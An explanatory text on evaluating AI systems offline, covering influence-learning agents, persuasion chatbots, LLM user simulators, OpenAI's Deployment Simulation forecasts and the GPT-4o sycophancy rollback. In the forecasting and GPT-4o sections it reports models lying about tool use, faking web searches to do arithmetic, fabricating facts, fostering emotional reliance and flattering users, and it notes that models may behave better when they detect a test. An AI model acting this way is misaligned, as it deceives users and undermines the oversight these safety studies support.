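### Joining familiar steps into a new strategy

A strategy can be new even if every step in it already appears in the log. In the hotel game, three possible moves over ten rounds give 59,049 sequences, and a new rule can produce some that no earlier player faced. *Learning to Influence Human Behavior with Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Hong, Levine and Dragan, 2023) showed that an algorithm can use records of ordinary human behaviour to find useful sequences of this kind.

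The researchers used a simplified version of *Overcooked*, a video game in which two players cook and serve soup together. In one test, the team earned double if the human partner delivered the soup, but the partner didn't know this. The agent learned to put a plate on the counter near the partner and walk away. In one game, the partner dropped the onion they were carrying, picked up the plate and served the soup. They checked that nobody in the training data had used this tactic.

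The data did contain its parts. In some games, a player had picked up a plate by mistake and put it down on a counter. In others, a player had picked up a plate that happened to be nearby and used it. The algorithm joined the two by scoring each action by its expected future reward, as tree backup does. Leaving out some details, each logged step updates Q(s,a), the score of action a in situation s, towards

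r + γ max Q(s′,a′)

where r is the immediate reward, s′ is the next situation, and γ, a number slightly below 1, makes later rewards count a little less.

Suppose that a partner with a plate nearby uses it half of the time to deliver a soup worth 2 points. Having a plate near the partner is then worth about 1 point. If a step in another game leads to this situation, such as putting a plate down, the formula gives that step a score of almost 1, even if the player who took it gained nothing. The agent can then choose to put the plate down on purpose. The method also lowers the scores of actions missing from the data, which keeps the agent close to moves people have made.

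The trajectory weights described earlier would give no direct estimate of this tactic's value, because the data contain no complete example of it. The step-by-step score can still produce an estimate by assuming that the partner's response depends only on the current situation. That is plausible in a kitchen, where a plate left by mistake looks the same as one left on purpose, but less so in a conversation. A customer might answer a friendly question about their family and comply with a warning about their files, but respond quite differently to a warning that uses what they just said about their children.

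The agents learned their tactics from old data, but the researchers needed live games to show that the tactics worked. They tested the agents with ten people, playing 30 short games for each method and kitchen layout. The trained agent earned more than agents that imitated the people in the data. In a second experiment, an agent learned to block its partner's path to the onions until the partner switched to tomatoes, which earned more. When the researchers replaced the human with a program that always fetched onions, all the methods did about equally well, which suggests that the agent's advantage had come from influencing people.

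### From kitchens to conversations

Hong, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Interactive Dialogue Agents via Reinforcement Learning on Hindsight Regenerations*, extended this approach to persuasion. They started with 1,017 conversations in which one person asked another to donate up to $2 to Save the Children. They used a language model to review each finished conversation and suggest better things the persuader could have said. They then used a second model, trained on the original conversations, to generate possible continuations, and a language model to estimate the resulting donations. Finally, they trained a new persuader on both the real and generated conversations.

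This adds new messages to the data, but the responses to them are predictions. The new persuader raised an average of 0.85 from simulated users, compared with 0.40 for a language model that chose from a list of persuasion strategies. With 15 real people, the averages were 0.57 and 0.51, and individual results varied so much that the difference could easily be due to chance. The researchers point out that half of the simulated users were unfriendly or sceptical, a larger share than among the real ones, and that the new persuader was best at handling sceptics. The new persuader came first with both simulated and real users. A model that imitated successful human persuaders scored slightly higher in simulation than the one with the list of strategies, but it raised an average of only 0.31 from real people, the least of the six systems.

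Tests with simulated people can also underrate a policy. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2026), in *DiPS*, used logged conversations to train a system that persuades residents to leave their homes during a wildfire, choosing at each turn between the styles of earlier human operators. With simulated residents, it succeeded 63% of the time and came last of three systems. With people playing the residents, it came first with 79%, compared with 74% for a language model given no past conversations. These percentages give each resident character equal weight. The new system succeeded in 44 of 54 conversations and the language model in 42 of 54, so the human test gives little evidence that either is better. Five of the characters were new to the system, but all its persuasion styles came from the logs.

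### Language models in place of people

Several recent studies have compared simulated responses with real people's more directly. In *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away*, Chen (2026) used 2,790 conversations between an automated sales agent and real customers of a Chinese matchmaking service, 793 of which ended in a payment. Chen gave a language model the start of each conversation, asked it to write the customer's next message, and compared that message with the real one.

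The simulator was realistic for customers who eventually paid but made the others too receptive. Customers who didn't pay resisted in 25.1% of their real messages but only 13.5% of their simulated ones. After a sales pitch, 75% of simulated customers seemed to be considering the offer, compared with 45% of real ones. A company that tested a pushier sales tactic on these simulated customers would therefore probably overestimate how well it works. Adding an instruction that customers could lose interest made the simulated customers less receptive on average, but it made those who went on to buy too negative.

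Language models also have trouble predicting changes in belief. In *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments*, Pohl, Mehta and colleagues (2026) asked six models to imitate 391 people in Britain who had read Reddit comments on three topics. The models changed their opinions more often than the people did, but by smaller amounts, and failed to rank the comments by how convincing they were. In *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?*, Chen, Chen and Li (2026) found that models were harder to persuade when asked to observe a discussion instead of playing the person in it. The size of this effect depended on the persuasion strategy, so the wording of the instructions could change which strategy looks best.

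Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026), in *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, had more success with a simulator that explicitly tracks a set of related beliefs and updates them after each message. They asked people to rate their agreement with a claim after every message from a chatbot. About half barely changed their minds, while the rest moved substantially at first and then drifted part of the way back. Another language model rated how human the responses looked, giving the new simulator 81 out of 100, real people 80 and an ordinary simulator 65. These ratings are weaker evidence than correct predictions of an unfamiliar tactic's effect, but the choice of simulator did change the ranking of the chatbots being tested.

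Results have been better in games with clear choices. *Can LLMs Replace Economic Choice Prediction Labs?* found that models trained on games played by language models could predict people's choices better than models trained on human games, though it didn't test them on unfamiliar strategies. *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart, 2026) compared pairs of language models on thousands of human decisions. One model in each pair had only learned to predict text, while the other had further training to give responses people approve of. In a game where a seller recommends products over 20 rounds, the models without further training predicted buyers' choices better in 32 of 36 comparisons. The sellers were language models that wrote their own messages, so this test, unlike the hotel game, wasn't limited to a fixed set of reviews. In the first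 round of the multi-round games, before the players had any history, the models with further training did better.

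## Replaying logged conversations with new language models, 2024–2026

A company can test a new chatbot through *conversation replay*, which means cutting off a logged conversation after one of the user's messages and having the new model write the next reply. This resembles the replay of Yahoo's news log, but every click counted there was a real visitor's response to the article shown. Two language models rarely write the same long reply, so the new model's replies are ones that no user has read. Engineers can check whether such a reply is accurate, rude or manipulative, but the log doesn't contain anyone's reaction to it.

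In the formula for a policy's value, conversation replay puts a grader's verdict in place of q(x,a), the users' average response:

Σₓ p₀(x) Σₐ π(a|x) g(x,a)

Here p₀(x) is how often each conversation occurred under the old model, and g(x,a) is 1 if the grader finds a particular fault in the reply and 0 if not. A grader can label any reply, including one that uses a tactic the old model never tried, so the formula can cover actions missing from the log. However, it no longer includes the users' responses.

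For example, conversation replay could show how often a new booking chatbot falsely confirms a reservation, but not how many people would believe it.

### How Deployment Simulation works

OpenAI published a large test of conversation replay in June 2026, under the name Deployment Simulation. The paper is by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. Two of its authors, Marcus Williams and Micah Carroll, had earlier worked on the study of chatbots that learned to manipulate simulated users. The procedure has five steps:

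1. Pick user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model. Keep each conversation up to and including the chosen message, which gives a *prefix*, and delete everything after it.
2. Have the unreleased model write the next reply, in an environment that imitates the real product.
3. Run an automated audit of the new replies, looking for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody was tracking.
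4. Have another language model, with fixed instructions, grade the replies for each tracked kind of misbehaviour. The share of faulty replies is the forecast.
5. After release, apply the same graders to real conversations with the new model and compare the two rates.

The researchers used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations with four models, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, between August 2025 and March 2026. They removed identifying information and used only conversations from people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. They left out business customers, temporary chats and conversations with attached files, so the results describe only part of ChatGPT's traffic.

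They tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven concern harmful content, such as harassment or unsafe advice about self-harm. The other nine mostly concern dishonesty or poor work, such as inventing web search results. The graders looked only at the last reply in each conversation.

Real prefixes also make it harder for a model to notice that it is being tested, which matters if the model behaves better when it notices. When asked to classify conversations as real use or evaluation, GPT-5.2 labelled 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones as evaluations, compared with at least 98.9% of those in each group of traditional tests.

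### The forecasts for GPT-5.4

The researchers registered their GPT-5.4 forecasts before its release. They then improved the simulation and registered new forecasts in April 2026, a day before they first looked at the production results. They therefore made the final forecasts without knowing the outcome, but after the release, too late to inform the launch. The researchers studied GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 retrospectively.

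OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5 across the launches. If the true rate were 10 per 100,000 replies, a typical forecast would be about 15 or 7. The table shows some of the forecasts for GPT-5.4, in faulty replies per 100,000.

| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
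| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Needless requests for confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

In the first row, the simulation predicted the new rate of lying about tools to within 5%, even though that rate had tripled. The worst failure is in the last row, for *calculator hacking*, which means using the web browser to do arithmetic while pretending to have searched for something. The simulation predicted a large fall, but the behaviour tripled, leaving the forecast about 21 times too low.

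The fourth row is the most relevant to influence on users because it covers replies that encourage harmful dependence or manipulate the user. Its forecast was a third of the true rate. Even a perfect forecast would give only the rate of replies that encourage dependence, not the number of people who became dependent.

The researchers compared the simulation with two simpler methods, one of which was OpenAI's existing set of tests, Challenging Prompts, which uses real messages that made earlier models misbehave. The tests cover nine kinds of harmful content, which gave 27 cases across the three launches. In 13 of these, the actual rate of harmful content changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of the 13 and Challenging Prompts in seven. Only four of the 13 came from the blind forecasts for GPT-5.4, and the simulation got all four right while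 Challenging Prompts got two. Three of Challenging Prompts' six misses were for extremism, where its prompts had produced no unsafe replies from any of the models and so couldn't predict a change. Across all 27 cases, including the smaller changes, the simulation was right in 20 and Challenging Prompts in 16.

The other baseline assumed that GPT-5.4 would misbehave as often as GPT-5.2. The simulation did better on 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse, and the statistical test showed no evidence of an overall improvement (p = 0.66). Fabricated facts and calculator hacking worsened the average most. The researchers note that this baseline is hard to beat because many rates hardly changed between the two models.

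They also report that the simulation was closer in eight of the 11 categories that changed by a factor of at least 1.5. That comparison is a bit generous to the simulation, because a forecast of no change must be wrong by at least that factor in those categories, and nobody knows before release which categories they will be. The simulation was closer in only three of the other nine categories. The result is still useful to a developer who mainly worries about unexpected changes, since assuming no change can never predict one.

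The paper discloses that, after seeing the results, the researchers found a mistake in how they had calculated the Challenging Prompts forecasts. Fixing it strengthened that baseline and weakened the evidence against it from p = 0.006 to p = 0.047, so they no longer call that result confirmatory.

The researchers also found that the audit in the third step would have revealed calculator hacking before the release of GPT-5.1, the model in which it first appeared. This was the only new kind of misalignment they knew of in the ChatGPT traffic they studied, so the result comes from a single case.

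### Where the errors came from

A forecast can be wrong because the test environment differs from the real product, or because people's conversations with the new model differ from the old ones. To separate the two, the researchers also had GPT-5.4 reply to prefixes from its own deployment. The total error is then a product of two ratios:

forecast / actual rate = (forecast / rate on GPT-5.4's own prefixes) × (rate on GPT-5.4's own prefixes / actual rate)

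The first ratio compares the same model in the same test environment on old and new prefixes, so it isolates the effect of the old conversations. The second uses GPT-5.4's own conversations on both sides, so it isolates the effect of the environment. The two effects can offset each other. For example, if the old prefixes double a rate and the environment halves it, the forecast looks perfect.

The environment caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect environment, the biggest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5, so the environment alone made the rate for calculator hacking at least eight times too low. OpenAI had generated the test replies with different software from what serves ChatGPT. The researchers suspect this difference was the main cause and say they have since fixed it.

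Tool use is harder to replay because a web search returns different results a month later, and letting an unreleased agent edit real files or send real requests could cause the harm the test is meant to predict. In a separate experiment with about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI's own staff, the researchers had another language model imitate the tools. At first, a model asked to pick the real session from a pair chose the simulated one only 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected by chance, after the imitating model was given the original session, a copy of the code from that date, past tool responses and read-only access to some services.

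The error from using old prefixes was small, which is some of the best evidence available on how much users' adaptation affects these forecasts. The GPT-5.4 prefixes came from one to three weeks after release, so they include any changes in users' behavior by then. These changes never altered a rate by more than a factor of about 2.5. But GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 are similar products, and three weeks is short compared with the 21 months over which Pandora's listeners kept reacting to extra advertisements. The researchers warn against assuming that the method would still work after a big change in what a model can do.

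Forecasts from much older conversations were less accurate. The researchers repeated the test with 100,000 conversations from 2023 and 2024 in WildChat, a public dataset that outsiders could use without access to OpenAI's logs. The average error was a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private data, and the WildChat forecasts were right about which of two models would misbehave more in about 64% of comparisons. Few people in 2023 were asking chatbots to use tools or do long tasks, and *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) reports that errors on the six categories most connected with such work were about 37 times as large as on the rest.

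### After the next reply

Deployment Simulation generates one reply per conversation. The prefix may contain many earlier exchanges, but the old model wrote the replies in them. If a new model flatters people more, a user who has talked to it for an hour may ask for different things by the thirtieth message. The replay would instead give the new model messages from a user who had spent that hour with the old one.

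When a replay continues the logged conversation after a new model's reply, the user's next message still responds to the old model's reply. An engineer's blog post, *Shadow Replay Punishes the Model That Would Have Changed the Conversation*, describes a team that nearly abandoned a new model because of this mismatch. The model won only 47% of comparisons with the old one, although it had ranked clearly higher in its vendor's tests. When the new model asked a useful question, the logged user's next message didn't answer it, and the automated judge counted this against the model.

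The alternative is to simulate the user as well. Williams and colleagues tried simulating several turns in early experiments and found no meaningful improvement in their forecasts, though they give no figures. The result is plausible because their prefixes already come from every stage of real conversations. But they were forecasting how often the model's replies contain a fault, and the graders never measured how those replies affect users, so the finding doesn't suggest that users are unaffected. Simulating the user would also bring back the problems of the last section, where language models playing customers were too receptive to a sales pitch.

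The method can also miss rare events. OpenAI says it can't be expected to measure anything that happens in fewer than one in 200,000 messages. Williams and colleagues give the example of a catastrophic failure in one conversation out of ten million. A simulation of a million conversations would have only about a 10% chance of containing it. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users in April 2025, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, so if each had one conversation a week, the failure would happen about 50 times a week. The researchers suggest oversampling riskier conversations and correcting for this with weights, but that wouldn't reveal a failure that only appears when people start using a new feature.

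### Why weights fail for long replies

The inverse-propensity estimator could in principle recover what conversation replay leaves out, because it uses real users' responses to the old model's replies. The size of the importance weights makes this difficult.

A language model writes one *token* at a time, which is a word or part of a word. The probability of a whole reply is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so the weight is a product too:

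w = Πₜ π(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁) / π₀(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

Here x is the conversation so far and yₜ is token t of the reply. *VESPO* (2026), which describes a method for training language models that has to handle the same weights, notes that their variance grows exponentially with length. The same growth made long sequences of visits hard to evaluate, but here it happens within a single message.

Suppose that at every token the old model chooses evenly between two options and the new model chooses between them 60:40. Each token multiplies the average squared weight by

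0.6²/0.5 + 0.4²/0.5 = 1.04

After 200 tokens, the average squared weight is about 2,550. By the rule of thumb used earlier for news readers, a million logged replies are then as informative as about 390 equally weighted ones. After 500 tokens, a million replies are less informative than a single equally weighted one. A typical reply of that length has a weight of about 0.00004, so the estimate depends almost entirely on a few unusual replies with enormous weights.

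Landesberg and Narayan (2025), in *Causal Judge Evaluation*, tested this approach on 4,961 real prompts from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare language models. The logged replies came from Meta's Llama 3.3 with a standard set of instructions. For three systems that differed from this one, the effective sample size was less than 1% of the log's actual size, or fewer than 50 replies.

The researchers also evaluated an exact copy of the old system. All of its weights should have been 1, but the effective sample size was only 26% of the log's actual size. The researchers had computed the probabilities by feeding each logged reply back through the model, and the results were unreliable, possibly because the software split the text into tokens differently the second time. So the propensities can be wrong even when a company knows exactly which model wrote the replies.

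Smoothing the weights raised the effective sample size, the usual diagnostic, to over 80% of the log's size. It didn't improve the estimates, which ranked pairs of systems correctly 47% of the time, slightly worse than chance. The old system had written too few replies like those the new systems would write, and adjusting the weights can't add the missing replies.

Generating new replies worked much better. A cheap language model scored the replies, and its scores were corrected against those of a better judge, GPT-5, on a sample. The corrected scores gave the right order 94% of the time. No person rated any of the replies, so the test shows only that a cheap model can predict an expensive model's scores, which is still useful.

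### Estimating people's ratings

Some researchers have made the weights manageable by limiting what counts as an action. In *Off-Policy Evaluation from Logged Human Feedback*, Bhargava, Jain and colleagues (2024) consider a log in which people ranked a short list of replies. They aim to estimate how often a new model's first choice would also be the person's.

Their best idea is to use the information a ranking gives about every reply on the list. Suppose someone saw two replies and preferred the second. If the new model, given the same two, would put the second one first 70% of the time, the row counts as 0.7. The row needs a weight only to correct for differences in how likely each model was to produce that pair, in either order. If both models always choose from the same full list, that weight is 1.

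The test of the estimators used 500 prompts with seven ready-made replies each. The logging policy used one language model's probabilities, and the target policy mixed in another's. The new estimator was the most accurate for lists of more than two replies, and ordinary inverse-propensity weighting was the least accurate throughout. But the models only assigned probabilities to existing replies, so the results don't show how accurate the estimators would be for a chatbot that writes a new kind of reply.

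*Offline Policy Evaluation of Multi-Turn LLM Health Coaching with Real Users* (Ozolcer and Bae, 2025) uses real conversations between seven students and a health coach built on a language model. The students rated 280 of the coach's replies from one to five stars. Ozolcer and Bae classified each reply only by which tool the coach used, if any, and whether the answer was concise or detailed. This left eight possible actions instead of a vast number of possible texts.

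Always using a tool got the highest estimated total score, 0.304 (95% interval 0.001 to 0.524), compared with 0.044 (−0.045 to 0.198) for never using one, but the intervals overlap. The total also depends heavily on how the researchers combined its parts. When they estimated tool success and engagement separately from satisfaction, always using a tool scored slightly lower on both. The total weighted these parts differently for users with different levels of health literacy, which reversed the order.

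The researchers mainly argue that an average can hide harm to some users. They estimated that constant tool use would lower satisfaction by 1.4 standard deviations for people with low health literacy and high self-confidence. The warning is sensible, but they divided seven people into four groups, so at least one group had a single member. They also had to reconstruct the propensities from the log. They say they are evaluating single replies and don't claim to measure the long-run value of a coaching policy.

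Such a coarse description can hide a new tactic, as with the false warning about deleted files. If a coach began to flatter its users but kept its tools and answer length the same, it would get the same estimate.

A newer method compares replies by meaning. Xiang, Zhang and Cai (2026), in *OTROPE*, start with human ratings of an old model's replies and have a language model judge both the old replies and the new ones. The estimate is

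V̂ = (judge's average score for the new replies) + Σᵢ wᵢ (human ratingᵢ − judge's scoreᵢ)

where the sum runs over the old replies. The second term corrects the judge using the mistakes it made on old replies, with larger weights wᵢ for those closest in meaning to what the new model writes. The method never needs the probability of a reply.

In tests with votes from Chatbot Arena, Xiang and colleagues' method estimated how often people would prefer GPT-4's replies to those of other models. Its estimates were off by 3 to 5 percentage points on average, while a doubly robust estimator's were off by 9 to 13. This is the most direct evidence so far that old human ratings can help predict new ones. The method assumes that the judge makes similar mistakes on replies with similar meanings, and that the old model covered the range of meanings the new one will produce. Software that measures meaning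 can rate honest praise and flattery as very similar. Xiang and colleagues leave multi-turn conversations to future work, so the method predicts a vote on one reply, not any later effect on the person.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Even a live trial can miss harm if the company measures the wrong response, as OpenAI's account of a failed ChatGPT update shows.

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out a new version of GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says that the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. The company began withdrawing it on 28 April.

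Offline evaluations of the update generally looked good. In an A/B test, the small number of users who tried it seemed to like it, judging by their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their choices between pairs of replies, and how they used the product. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy that could have supported their impression. It trusted the users' positive signals over the testers, and later called this the wrong decision.

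In the A/B test, unlike in a replay of old conversations, real people read the new model's replies and reacted to them. But the test measured approval, and users may well press thumbs-up when the model praises their reckless plans. The training made this problem worse because OpenAI was testing whether users approved of a model it had trained partly to win their approval. The update had added thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a training reward, which OpenAI thinks helped make the model more agreeable.

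A longer test might have helped. In its first statement about the rollback, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. Users may enjoy flattery for a week and tire of it by the second month, or they may come to depend on it. If they come to depend on it, a longer test would make the model look even better unless someone also checked how the users were doing.

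Conversation replay could probably have caught the flattery, since it was visible in the replies, but only if someone had looked for it. The 20 categories that OpenAI tracked a year later include encouraging emotional reliance and reinforcing delusions, but not flattery in general. OpenAI also gives no figures for how the update affected people in the few days it was live, such as how many acted on bad advice. Grading the replies from those days would show only what people were told.
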